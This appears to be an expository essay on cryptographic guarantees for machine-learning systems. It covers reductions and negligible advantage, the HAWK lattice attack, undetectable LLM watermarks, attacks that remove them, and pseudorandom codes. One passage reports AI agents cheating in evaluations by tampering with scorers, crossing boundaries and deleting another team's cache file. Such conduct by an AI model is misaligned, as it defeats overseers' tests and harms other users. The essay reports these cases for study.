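# Cryptographic-strength guarantees that already apply to machine learning systems

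## What a cryptographic guarantee says and how it differs from a measured failure rate

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute safely when somebody is trying to interfere. It covers secret writing, signatures that outsiders cannot forge, and proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. Modern cryptographers state their results as theorems that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem, one that nobody knows how to solve in a feasible amount of time. By contrast, the evidence about machine learning systems usually comes from engineers running them on test cases and counting the failures.

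In a few settings, machine learning systems come with cryptographic guarantees. A developer can hide a watermark in a model's text that only someone with a secret key can detect. A company can prove that specific weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) produced a given answer, and a processor can sign a report of which weights it has loaded. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a certificate that a given program produced a given output, and write that under standard assumptions an attacker can forge it only with negligible probability. "Negligible" and "assumptions" are technical terms, and the certificate's value depends on both.

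### The form of the guarantee

Every scheme has a security parameter, written λ, a whole number that sets the key length and therefore how hard the scheme is to break. An efficient adversary is any algorithm, possibly randomized, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ^3. A function of λ is negligible if, for every polynomial, it falls below one over that polynomial once λ is large enough. For example, 2^-λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses this definition. An efficient adversary has time for only polynomially many attempts, and a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeds is also negligible.

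Anyone can guess a coin toss correctly half the time, so cryptographers count only an adversary's success beyond blind guessing, which they call its advantage. For forging a signature, where a blind guess practically never works, the advantage is the probability of success. For telling two sources of data apart, it is the difference between how often the adversary answers "yes" to one source and how often it answers "yes" to the other. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage at telling them apart.

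Almost all such results need a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves some problem P. Factoring the product of two large primes is the familiar example. To get from the assumption to the scheme, cryptographers use a proof by reduction. They suppose that some efficient algorithm A breaks the scheme, and from it they build a second algorithm B that attacks P. B takes an instance of P, disguises it as a public key, runs A on that key, and converts whatever A outputs into a solution. If B is efficient and succeeds about as often as A does, then A cannot exist unless P is easy. The finished theorem usually has this shape:

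For every efficient adversary A, there is an efficient algorithm B such that (advantage of A against the scheme) ≤ (advantage of B against P) + (a negligible term).

*Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme* (2026) contains a very short reduction. Falcon is a signature scheme on its way to becoming a US standard. Its public key is a quotient h = g/f, computed modulo a number q, and its secret key is f and g. Finding f and g from h is, by definition, the NTRU problem, so an attacker's advantage at recovering the secret key is at most some efficient algorithm's advantage at NTRU. Most reductions take many pages, but they end in the same kind of inequality.

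A guarantee "for every efficient adversary" covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test suite can do. But it assumes that P is hard. If P turns out to be easy, the proof is still valid but offers no protection.

### Some standard tools

A hash function compresses data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if no efficient adversary can find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, but a generic search for one in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts.

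A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A developer can hash a model's weights together with some random bits and publish the result. The developer can later open the commitment by releasing the weights and the random bits, which lets anyone recompute the hash. The commitment should be hiding (the string reveals nothing about the weights) and binding (the developer cannot open it to different weights).

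Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner signs with the secret key, and anyone can verify with the public one. The usual requirement is that an attacker who has already obtained signatures on many messages of their choosing still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one.

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function Fₖ that looks random to anyone without the key k. The definition that Christ and colleagues use is a good model of how such definitions work. Give a distinguisher D access either to Fₖ, for a random key, or to a truly random function f. It can submit whatever inputs it likes and see the outputs. Then for every efficient D,

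|Pr[D outputs 1 given Fₖ] − Pr[D outputs 1 given f]| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for a negligible function.

A proof system is complete if the verifier accepts true claims, and sound if the verifier has only a negligible probability of accepting false ones. Christ and colleagues call a watermark sound if text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector, and complete if the key holder recognises marked output, provided the model used enough randomness in writing it.

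### What a test can establish

Suppose a tester runs a system n times, independently, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once with more than 95% probability, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Ten thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 3 in 10,000. A bound of 2^-128, a common target in cryptography, would take about 10^39 trials without a failure, or about 3 × 10^22 years at a billion trials a second.

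AI agents are far from the point where this limit would matter. *Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which a cryptographer would write as about 2^-7. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. For example, one agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

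These figures are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even if a model never cheated in 125 runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4%, and that generously treats repeats of the same scenario as independent. Larger samples lower the bound slowly. Gray Swan also lists 5.7 million attempts by competitors to break models' safeguards, of which 157,308 succeeded. If all of them had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been about 5 in 10 million, or 2^-21.

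A measured failure rate probably has worse limitations than sample size. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate on inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, but an attacker searches for inputs that fail. Failures also have to be recognised before they can be counted. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A forged signature doesn't present this problem, because verification is a short computation that anyone can repeat.

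A large advantage of measurement is that it needs no hardness assumption and testers can apply it to anything they can recognise. That includes cheating, which nobody has defined mathematically with enough precision to use in a theorem.

### Why repetition works for a proof and not for a model

Cryptographers reach error rates like 2^-128 without running 10^39 trials, often by repeating a weak check. A classic example is Freivalds' method for checking matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about n^3 multiplications. The checker instead picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n^2 multiplications.

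If the claim is true, the two sides always agree. If it is false, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in position j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of r's j-th entry makes that row's product with r zero, so the checker misses the error with probability at most 1/2. The probability of missing it with two independent vectors is at most 1/4, and with 128 it is at most 2^-128.

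The bound of 1/2 holds for each wrong C separately, as long as C is fixed before the checker draws r, because the only randomness in the argument is the checker's own. It therefore applies whether C came from a faulty chip or from a cheat who knows the method in detail.

Asking a language model the same question 128 times does not give the same guarantee. Sampling varies the wording and sometimes the answer, but every answer comes from the same weights, and a flaw in the weights affects them all. Suppose a model always gets 1% of questions wrong and always gets the other 99% right. A tester would measure an error rate of 1% and, treating repeated answers as independent, might expect three wrong answers in a row on one question in a million. The model would actually give three wrong answers in a row on 1% of questions, and the rate would be the same for three thousand. Repetition removes only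 the error that comes from sampling, so an attacker who has found one of the bad questions can keep using it.

### Asymptotic and concrete, computational and statistical

"Negligible" is an asymptotic term that describes what happens as λ grows without limit, but a user has to pick one λ. The function λ^(-log λ), with the logarithm in base 2, is negligible by the definition above, yet it equals 2^-49 at λ = 128 and does not reach 2^-128 until λ is around 2,500. A purely asymptotic theorem can therefore hold for a scheme that is weak at every practical key length.

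Concrete security replaces the limit with numbers by bounding the probability that an attacker with a given amount of computing time succeeds. Security is usually expressed in bits, where k bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^k operations. A reduction can lose some of these bits. *Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme* requires an advantage of at most 2^-b for b bits of security, but its bound multiplies the NTRU advantage by (4Q + 1)^2, where Q is the number of queries the attacker makes. With Q at 2^30, about a billion, that factor is roughly 2^64, so the theorem delivers 128 bits only if an attacker's advantage at NTRU is below 2^-192. Designers sometimes ignore such losses because they think the losses come from the proof technique and do not correspond to any real attack. They may well be right, but the theorem does not support the security level they then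 quote.

Computational guarantees hold only against efficient adversaries, while statistical guarantees hold even against adversaries with unlimited computing power and need no hardness assumption. Freivalds' check is statistical. An undetectable watermark has to be computational, since an observer with unlimited time could try every key. A commitment can be statistically hiding or statistically binding, but not both. If the string carries no information about the weights, then other weights fit it equally well, and a developer with unlimited computing power could find them.

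Better algorithms cannot weaken a statistical guarantee. They can weaken a computational one, sometimes after years of careful review.

### The case of HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2023 to a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute. Its security depends on a form of the lattice isomorphism problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *Beyond LWE* (2026) defines the problem as finding the rotation that relates two lattices, given a basis for each. Roughly, a HAWK public key describes a disguised copy of the integer grid, and the secret key undoes the disguise.

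The first warning came in 2024, when Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that broke one of HAWK's original assumptions. The designers amended the assumption to exclude it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew another symmetry of the right kind could recover keys fast enough that HAWK would have half as many bits of security. They did not have such a symmetry, and they concluded that HAWK's security was unaffected. NIST encouraged more analysis of this problem, then moved HAWK into its third round in May 2026.

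Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry that summer in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review, and the weakness was in its mathematics. The same model had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, but those were programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms, and a security proof does not cover such mistakes.

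*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker uses the public key to compute a new lattice that contains the symmetry as one of its shortest vectors, finds those vectors, and then uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn the symmetry into a working key. This is another proof by reduction, but this one helps the attacker, because it shows that anyone who can find shortest vectors in n/2 + 1 dimensions can recover a HAWK key. The closest earlier method needed n + 1 dimensions.

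| Version | Estimated cost before | Cost after | Bits lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 | Anthropic |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 | Straznickas and Weis |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 | Straznickas and Weis |

Anthropic writes that the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The attack halves the size of the lattice problem, so users would need keys twice as long to restore the old level of security. The bits of security fall by less than half, between 28% and 41% in these estimates.

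HAWK is asymptotically as secure as it was before. The new attack still takes exponential time, and an attacker's chance of success may still be negligible in λ. But HAWK's concrete security is weaker. The attack reduces the number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion, to 2^108, which is still out of reach. Straznickas and Weis broke HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a challenge, by recovering a key in a few hours on one server. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, 29 July. They explain on the Hawk website that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

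The HAWK attack does not discredit cryptography in general. It does not carry over to Falcon, and the same project's attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, reached only 7 of its 10 rounds and needs 2^105 chosen messages, so the full cipher is untouched. But the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of existing tools. Its author argues that public-key cryptography rests on a handful of conveniently structured problems that too few people have studied, whereas symmetric ciphers like AES are hard to unravel because they are messy.

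If that is right, guarantees that use the same word "negligible" deserve different amounts of trust, depending on the problem they rely on. The watermark of Christ and colleagues needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. The existence of such functions is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography, and it does not depend on any particular structured problem of the kind public-key schemes require.

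## Watermarks that cannot be told apart from ordinary output

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a company adds as its model writes, so that the company can recognise the text later. Early schemes changed what the model wrote. In the best-known one, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a hash of the last few tokens (words or word fragments) selects a "green" part of the vocabulary before each new token, and the sampling program makes green tokens slightly more likely. The detector then checks whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would predict.

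The signal changes the model's output, so users can detect it by submitting the same context many times and finding that some next tokens appear too often. The signal may also make the text worse, and Kirchenbauer's team could only put a bound on how much.

In 2023, Christ and colleagues published a watermarking scheme that leaves no detectable change in the output. They presented it at COLT, a conference on learning theory, in 2024. The scheme works for any language model.

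### The three properties

The paper defines a language model as a function that takes a prompt and the tokens generated so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. A watermarking scheme adds three algorithms. Setup generates a secret key. Wat takes a prompt and the key and generates a response. Detect takes a text and the key and returns true or false. Detect does not take the prompt as input because someone checking a text, such as a teacher reading an essay, rarely knows what prompt was used.

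The scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient distinguisher D,

|Pr[D outputs 1 given Model and ordinary responses] − Pr[D outputs 1 given Model and Wat]| ≤ negl(λ).

D may send any prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier responses. It can also look up the unmarked model's exact probabilities, which most real users cannot do. Only the key is hidden from it. No benchmarks are needed to show that the watermark preserves quality, because any efficient test that could show marked responses were worse would be a successful distinguisher.

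Soundness requires a negligible chance of a false alarm on every fixed text. The only randomness is in the choice of key, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how people write. Detectors based on writing style lack this guarantee. Christ and colleagues point to students who were falsely accused because of such tools, and note that non-native English writers are at greater risk.

However, soundness covers only text that is independent of the key. If a student pastes one marked paragraph into an otherwise original essay, the guarantee does not apply, and a detector that searches for marked passages should flag the essay. A positive result is therefore evidence that some of the text came from the marked model, but not necessarily the whole essay.

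Completeness depends on how much randomness went into a response, which Christ and colleagues measure by empirical entropy. For a response x to a given prompt, it is

Hₑ(x) = −log₂ Pr[the model responds with x],

or roughly the number of random bits that the model used up in producing x. A response that had one chance in 1,024 has an empirical entropy of 10 bits. A scheme is b(L)-complete if there is only a negligible probability that Wat produces a response of length L with at least b(L) bits of empirical entropy and Detect then misses it.

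These properties together require a secret key. If anyone could run Detect, a distinguisher could run it on a long response. Detect would return true for the marked model, by completeness, and false for the original, by soundness, so the watermark would be detectable. A company that wants everyone to be able to check texts can still publish its key. It then gives up undetectability, but the text remains just as good for any purpose unrelated to the key.

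### Putting the mark in

A simple scheme from the same paper shows the basic idea. The model generates responses until a keyed pseudorandom function maps a whole response to b zero bits, and the detector checks for those zeros. Unrelated text passes with probability 2^-b, but the model has to generate about 2^b responses to find one that passes. A false-positive rate of one in a million would therefore require generating about a million responses per answer.

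The main scheme avoids this problem by making a small keyed choice at every step. It first turns each token into bits. GPT-4's vocabulary had 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to number them. The model's probabilities for the next token determine the probability of each bit given the bits before it.

Suppose the next bit should be 1 with probability p. Ordinary sampling draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u ≤ p, and 0 otherwise. The watermarked model follows the same rule but gets u from the pseudorandom function. A uniform u is at most p with probability exactly p, so the bit has the right distribution whatever p is. Someone with the key can recompute u and see that the bits match it more closely than chance would explain.

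The detector scores each bit as ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) if it is 0. It needs only the text and the key to compute these scores, not p.

If the text has nothing to do with the key, u is uniform whatever the bit is, and the expected score is

∫₀¹ ln(1/u) du = 1.

In marked text, the bit is 1 when u lies between 0 and p, and 0 when u lies between p and 1. The expected score is then

∫₀ᵖ ln(1/u) du + ∫ₚ¹ ln(1/(1−u)) du
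= (p − p ln p) + ((1−p) − (1−p) ln(1−p))
= 1 + ln 2 · H(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of the bit. Entropy is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome.

Most of the extra score comes from unlikely bits. If p is 0.11, the model writes a 1 only when u is at most 0.11, so every such bit scores at least ln(1/0.11), or about 2.2. On average, a marked bit to which the model gave probability q scores ln(1/q) more than an unmarked bit. Over a whole text, these excesses add up to ln 2 times its empirical entropy, so empirical entropy is the natural measure of how easily the key holder can detect the mark.

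### A worked example

If the less likely value of every bit has probability 0.11, the entropy is 0.5 per bit. On average, unrelated text scores 1 per bit and marked text scores 1 + 0.5 ln 2, or about 1.347. A threshold halfway between these scores is 1.173.

The scores of unrelated bits are independent exponential random variables with mean 1. A standard bound for the sum of n of them is

Pr[sum ≥ (1+δ)n] ≤ e^(−n(δ − ln(1+δ))).

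With δ = 0.173, the exponent is about 0.0135 per bit. Christ and colleagues also use the bound e^(−δ²n/2), which limits the chance of missing a marked text whose empirical entropy is exactly 0.5n.

| Length in bits | Length in tokens | Expected score, unrelated | Expected score, marked | Threshold | False-positive bound | Miss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 1,000 | 1,347 | 1,173 | e^-13.5 | e^-15 |
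| 10,000 | 588 | 10,000 | 13,466 | 11,733 | e^-135 | e^-150 |

The first false-positive bound is about one in 700,000, or 2^-19. The second is about 2^-194, well below 2^-128. Ten times as much text multiplies the exponent by ten, so about a page is enough to reach cryptographic error rates.

The example's entropy of 0.5 per bit means 8.5 bits per token, but chatbots' text probably has much less. The exponent shrinks roughly with the square of the entropy. At one bit of entropy per token, a detector with its threshold set halfway would need about 3,900 tokens, instead of 59, to lower the false-positive bound to one in 700,000.

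### Why repeated prompts reveal nothing

The function needs an input from which to compute each u. The bit's position in the response works for a single response, but if a user sends the same prompt again, every u will be the same and the model will repeat its answer word for word, which would immediately reveal the watermark.

Each response therefore needs an identifier of its own, which the detector has to be able to recover. A counter would force the company to keep track of every response and the detector to try every count. A random label would have to appear in the text. Christ and colleagues use the beginning of the response itself:

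1. The model starts writing with true randomness, and the program adds up the empirical entropy of what it has written.
2. Once the total reaches λ bits, the program fixes the text so far as the seed r.
3. From then on, the program computes u for the i-th bit as Fₖ(r, i) and chooses the bit by the rule above.

Any particular opening with at least λ bits of empirical entropy has a probability of at most 2^-λ. The chance that a new response has the same seed as one of t − 1 earlier responses is therefore at most (t − 1) · 2^-λ. For λ = 128 and a billion earlier responses, that is about 2^-98. While no seed repeats, every input to the function is new. If the function were truly random, each u would be a fresh uniform number and the responses would have exactly the model's own distribution. The scheme uses a pseudorandom function, so an observer could detect the difference only by breaking that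 function. If a response never collects λ bits of entropy, the model finishes it unmarked.

The detector is not told where the opening ends, so it tries every possibility, which makes false alarms more likely. A threshold proportional to length, like the one in the example, would fail because the last few bits of almost any text score highly for some opening by chance. Christ and colleagues instead require the remaining n bits to score above n + λ√n. For each opening, unrelated text exceeds this threshold with probability at most (4/5)^λ, so the total probability of a false alarm for a text of L bits is at most L · (4/5)^λ.

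The higher threshold makes marks harder to detect. The completeness theorem covers responses with at least (4/ln 2) · λ√L bits of empirical entropy, where L is the response's length in bits. With λ = 128 and 0.5 bits of entropy per bit of response, a response must be about two million bits long, or 128,000 tokens, before the theorem applies. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary essay, although its constants are loose and a practical detector could do much better.

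A second version of the scheme can detect the watermark in an excerpt. Whenever the text has accumulated enough entropy, the scheme starts a new block and uses the previous one as its seed, so detection works on any excerpt that contains two whole consecutive blocks. The entropy requirement doubles, to (8/ln 2) · λ√L. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses this version as a component in larger schemes. The excerpt must be copied word for word. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) keeps the same basic definitions but changes the construction so that the watermark survives some editing.

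### Answers that cannot carry a mark

A model asked to recite the alphabet will give the same answer nearly every time. Each bit has a p of 0 or 1, so the text has zero empirical entropy. The value of u therefore makes no difference to what the model writes, and the text scores the same as unrelated text.

Any undetectable watermark needs entropy in the model's output. If a model has only one answer to a prompt, a watermark would have to change that answer, and an observer could detect the change with a single query. Christ and colleagues prove a more general version. If a scheme marks a non-negligible fraction of the responses that have at most t bits of empirical entropy, an observer can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t, which is practical when t is small.

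They also show why the definition has to depend on the actual response rather than the model's average entropy. A model might return an empty answer 99% of the time and otherwise write 10,000 random bits, which gives it an average entropy of over 100 bits. But soundness means the detector almost never flags an empty answer, and undetectability means the marked model must still give empty answers 99% of the time. So at most about 1% of its responses can carry a mark, however large the average entropy is.

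The need for entropy seriously limits these watermarks in practice. Short factual answers, standard code and quotations have little entropy, so they often cannot be watermarked. Creative writing has the most room for a watermark.

### Weaker promises in practice

Many schemes are distortion-free, meaning that a single response, averaged over the random choice of key, has the model's own distribution. Undetectability extends this to any number of responses that a user can feasibly request. Christ and colleagues describe a project by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with a guarantee between these two. Its marked and unmarked distributions match as long as no two outputs share a passage of a certain length, but an attacker who chooses the prompts can force such overlaps.

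Practical watermarking schemes and provably undetectable ones still tend to be different schemes. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme, tested on two small open models, and a theoretical one that is provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

The best-known commercial text watermark is SynthID-Text, which Google began applying to Gemini responses in 2024. Google can configure it to be distortion-free, which is a weaker guarantee than being undetectable to a user who sends many chosen prompts. Google warns in its documentation that detection works less well on factual answers and becomes much less reliable once someone thoroughly rewrites the text or translates it.

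A watermark of this kind can support the claim that a passage came from a particular company's model, with a false-positive rate that the company sets. A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the passage, because the text might have come from a model without a watermark, had too little entropy to carry one, or lost its mark in editing.

### The impossibility of unremovable watermarks

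People can remove a watermark even if they can't detect it. Christ and colleagues prove that anyone with a fairly strong form of query access to a model can remove any undetectable watermark, with a number of queries that grows linearly with the text's length. They also acknowledge that simpler attacks defeat their scheme.

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the output significantly worse, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even when the detection key is secret.

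In this setting, a function Q(x, y) grades response y to prompt x on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who has a watermarked response wants one without a watermark that has at least as high a grade. The new response need not mean the same thing. If the prompt asked for an essay, the attacker can use any unwatermarked essay that scores as well.

The first assumption is a quality oracle, which lets the attacker compute Q for any response. The second is a perturbation oracle, which randomly changes a response and has at least a fixed probability, ε_pert, of not lowering its quality. The attacker makes repeated changes and discards those that lower the quality, which produces a random walk through the good responses. Zhang and colleagues assume that this walk can get from any good response to any other (irreducibility) and does not move in a fixed cycle (aperiodicity).

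As a walk with these properties continues, its position depends less and less on where it started and approaches a stationary distribution determined only by the two oracles. Neither oracle depends on the secret key, so the final text is nearly independent of the key. The detector therefore flags such text only at its false-positive rate, ε_pos, which is kept low to protect innocent writers.

In the main theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1/10, the attack works about 9 times in 20. It uses on the order of t_max/ε_pert queries, where t_max is the mixing time, the number of steps until the walk's position barely depends on where it started. The factor of one half arises because the theorem assumes the walk is well connected only among responses of roughly median quality or better. If the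 walk also mixes among lower-quality responses, the success rate can approach 1 − ε_pos.

The theorem does not give a value for t_max, and the attack is useless if the walk needs 2^100 steps. Cryptographers can often relate one hardness assumption to another by a reduction, but the assumption that the walk is short enough depends on which texts readers consider good and how small changes connect them, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

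Zhang and colleagues give several reasons to believe their assumptions. Checking a response should be no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could be used to do the checking. If a prompt has only one good answer, the walk cannot reach another, but that answer cannot be watermarked either. They also expect progress in AI to favour the attacker. A capable enough model could follow a prompt with so many extra conditions that only one good response satisfies them all, leaving no room for a watermark. They offer this as a thought experiment, since the models of 2023 were not good enough to do it.

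They tested the attack on 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with three published watermarks. For Kirchenbauer's scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above the level of unmarked text to 1.6, and for the other two from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three averages ended below the usual detection threshold of 1.645. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the original text only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attackers used a much weaker model to make the changes. When that model wrote passages on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's text in all 40 cases, so the attack was not simply replacing Llama's text with equally good text from another model.

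### How well the assumptions hold

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them doubtful. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write 270 watermarked texts using three schemes, Kirchenbauer's and two that take account of meaning. They then altered the texts in seven ways, from swapping single words to rephrasing whole documents.

They could not compute the mixing time directly because there are far too many possible texts. Instead, they took two responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and had a language model guess which one the result came from. If the result no longer depended on where the walk started, the guesses would have been right half the time. Llama 3.1 70B identified the correct starting response in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the rest, even after as many as 1,000 changes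 to the text.

This is good evidence against rapid mixing. The theorem's proof relies on complete mixing, but an attacker may not need it, because a watermark can disappear long before a text becomes untraceable. A story may keep its plot and characters while losing the exact sequence of words that carried the watermark. In the same study, rephrasing sentence by sentence removed one of the watermarks in 75% of attempts.

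The quality oracle also performed worse than the theory requires. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human judgements of whether changes had damaged a text and tested automated judges against them, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4%, while the watermarked model judging its own output scored 66.9%. An attack involves many judgements in a row, so the errors accumulate.

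The walk may also not be irreducible. Two excellent stories can be so different that every version in between is a muddle, so a walk that accepts only good texts can never get from one to the other. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that the set of good responses may be split into disconnected parts. Larger changes, or brief dips in quality, might let the walk move between them.

The attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Ten volunteers compared the results with the originals, reviewing at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and attack. They judged about 60% of the apparent successes to be worse than the originals, which lowered the success rate to 10.5%.

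The average understates what a competent attacker could do because it covers all 21 combinations, including several that never worked, and an attacker would choose the best one. Sentence-by-sentence rephrasing of the weakest watermark succeeded 48.6% of the time after human review. For the most resistant watermark, the highest reviewed success rate was 18.1%. The automated judges are also from 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then.

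The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues prove that watermarks can be removed under certain conditions, and Harel-Canada and colleagues show that the tools of the time met those conditions poorly. Neither result gives a watermark cryptographic protection against removal. If an attack removes the watermark only 10% of the time, cheating becomes less convenient, but a cryptographer would call a signature scheme broken if forgers succeeded that often.

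Neither team attacked the scheme of Christ and colleagues. It would probably have been less robust than the others, because its detector recomputes every u from an exact stretch of the original text, and even light editing can break every such stretch.

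## Pseudorandom codes and watermarks that survive editing

The detector for a watermark like that of Christ, Gunn and Zamir needs an exact run of text, and the length of that run limits how much editing the watermark can survive. If the run is ℓ bits long, one wrong bit anywhere in it prevents a match, so schemes of this type tolerate only error rates well below 1/ℓ. A shorter run would tolerate more errors but repeat sooner. After about 2^(ℓ/2) outputs, some run will probably have occurred twice, and the correlated text after it reveals the watermark. For the watermark to survive errors in a fixed share of the text, say 5%, ℓ would have to stay small at every security level, and a handful of outputs would then reveal the watermark.

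Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair it if it is damaged. But redundancy is a pattern, and outsiders must not be able to find any pattern in an undetectable watermark. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn make the redundancy detectable only with a key. Their code produces strings that look random to everyone else, but the key holder can recognise a string even after somebody has changed part of it. A watermark needs only the simplest version, a zero-bit code, which carries no message beyond its presence.

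### Secret parity checks

All the arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. A parity check of weight t is a list of t positions in an n-bit string, and a string passes the check if those positions contain an even number of ones. Setting up the code takes three steps:

1. Pick r secret checks at random, each of weight t, and write them as the rows of a matrix P. Because t is small, P is sparse, meaning that it consists almost entirely of zeros.
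2. Pick a random matrix G with n rows and g columns, subject to every column passing every check, so that PG = 0.
3. Pick a random n-bit string z.

The secret key is P (together with z). G and z form the public key, which anyone may have. To produce a codeword, the encoder picks g random bits s and a noise string e, each bit of which is 1 with probability η, and outputs

x = Gs + e + z.

The detector adds z to the string it receives, which cancels the z already there, and counts the checks that fail. Since PG = 0,

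P(x + z) = PGs + Pe = Pe,

so only the noise can make a check fail. A string unrelated to the key fails about half the checks. The detector reports a watermark when fewer than (1/2 − r^(−1/4)) · r of them fail.

The noise provides secrecy. Without it, anyone who knew G could use linear algebra to test whether x + z was a sum of G's columns. The string z provides soundness. Without z, the all-zero string would pass every check under every key, so it would always count as marked.

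### Why the checks must be sparse, but not too sparse

A check passes if the noise has flipped an even number of its t positions. Give each position the value −1 if the noise flipped it and +1 if not. The average value is 1 − 2η, and the product of t independent values averages (1 − 2η)^t. The product is +1 exactly when the number of flips is even, so

Pr[the check passes] = (1 + (1 − 2η)^t)/2.

At a noise rate of 0.1, a check of weight 3 passes with probability 0.756. The probability falls to 0.554 at weight 10 and about 0.52 at weight 14, barely above the 0.5 expected for unrelated text.

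For a code of 2^17 bits (131,072) with 0.99n checks, the detector requires about 55.3% of checks to pass. With 10% noise, the pass rate just clears this threshold when the checks have weight 10, but falls short at weight 11. The threshold is very strict, since unrelated text would cross it with probability below e^-720. A company that accepted more false alarms could lower it and use somewhat heavier checks, but the signal would still shrink exponentially as the weight t grows.

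A small t therefore makes the mark easier to detect but also makes the secret checks easier to find. An attacker can test a guessed check on marked outputs, which pass a genuine check more than half the time. A few genuine checks are enough to build a working detector. A string of 2^17 bits has about 2^48 possible checks of weight 3 and about 2^202 of weight 14. If t stays constant as n grows, the number of candidates is a polynomial, roughly n^t, and an efficient attacker can try them all. If t grows much faster than log n, even the key holder cannot detect the mark.

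Christ and Gunn therefore set t proportional to log n. Trying every check then takes a quasipolynomial number of steps, about n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. So the code can meet the asymptotic definition of undetectability, but with a much smaller security margin than schemes whose best attacks take exponential time.

### The assumptions

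Learning parity with noise (LPN) is one of the best-known assumptions in theoretical cryptography. It is the assumption that if G is random, Gs + e looks like random bits even to someone who knows G. In this code, however, G is not quite random, because all its columns pass the secret checks. Christ and Gunn therefore need to show that nobody can tell G from a random matrix, and they have two ways of doing so.

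One proof that the code is pseudorandom assumes that both LPN and planted XOR are hard for polynomial-time attackers. Planted XOR is the problem of distinguishing a random linear space from one in which every member passes a single hidden sparse check. The code hides r checks, but Christ and Gunn prove that if one hidden check is undetectable, then so are r of them.

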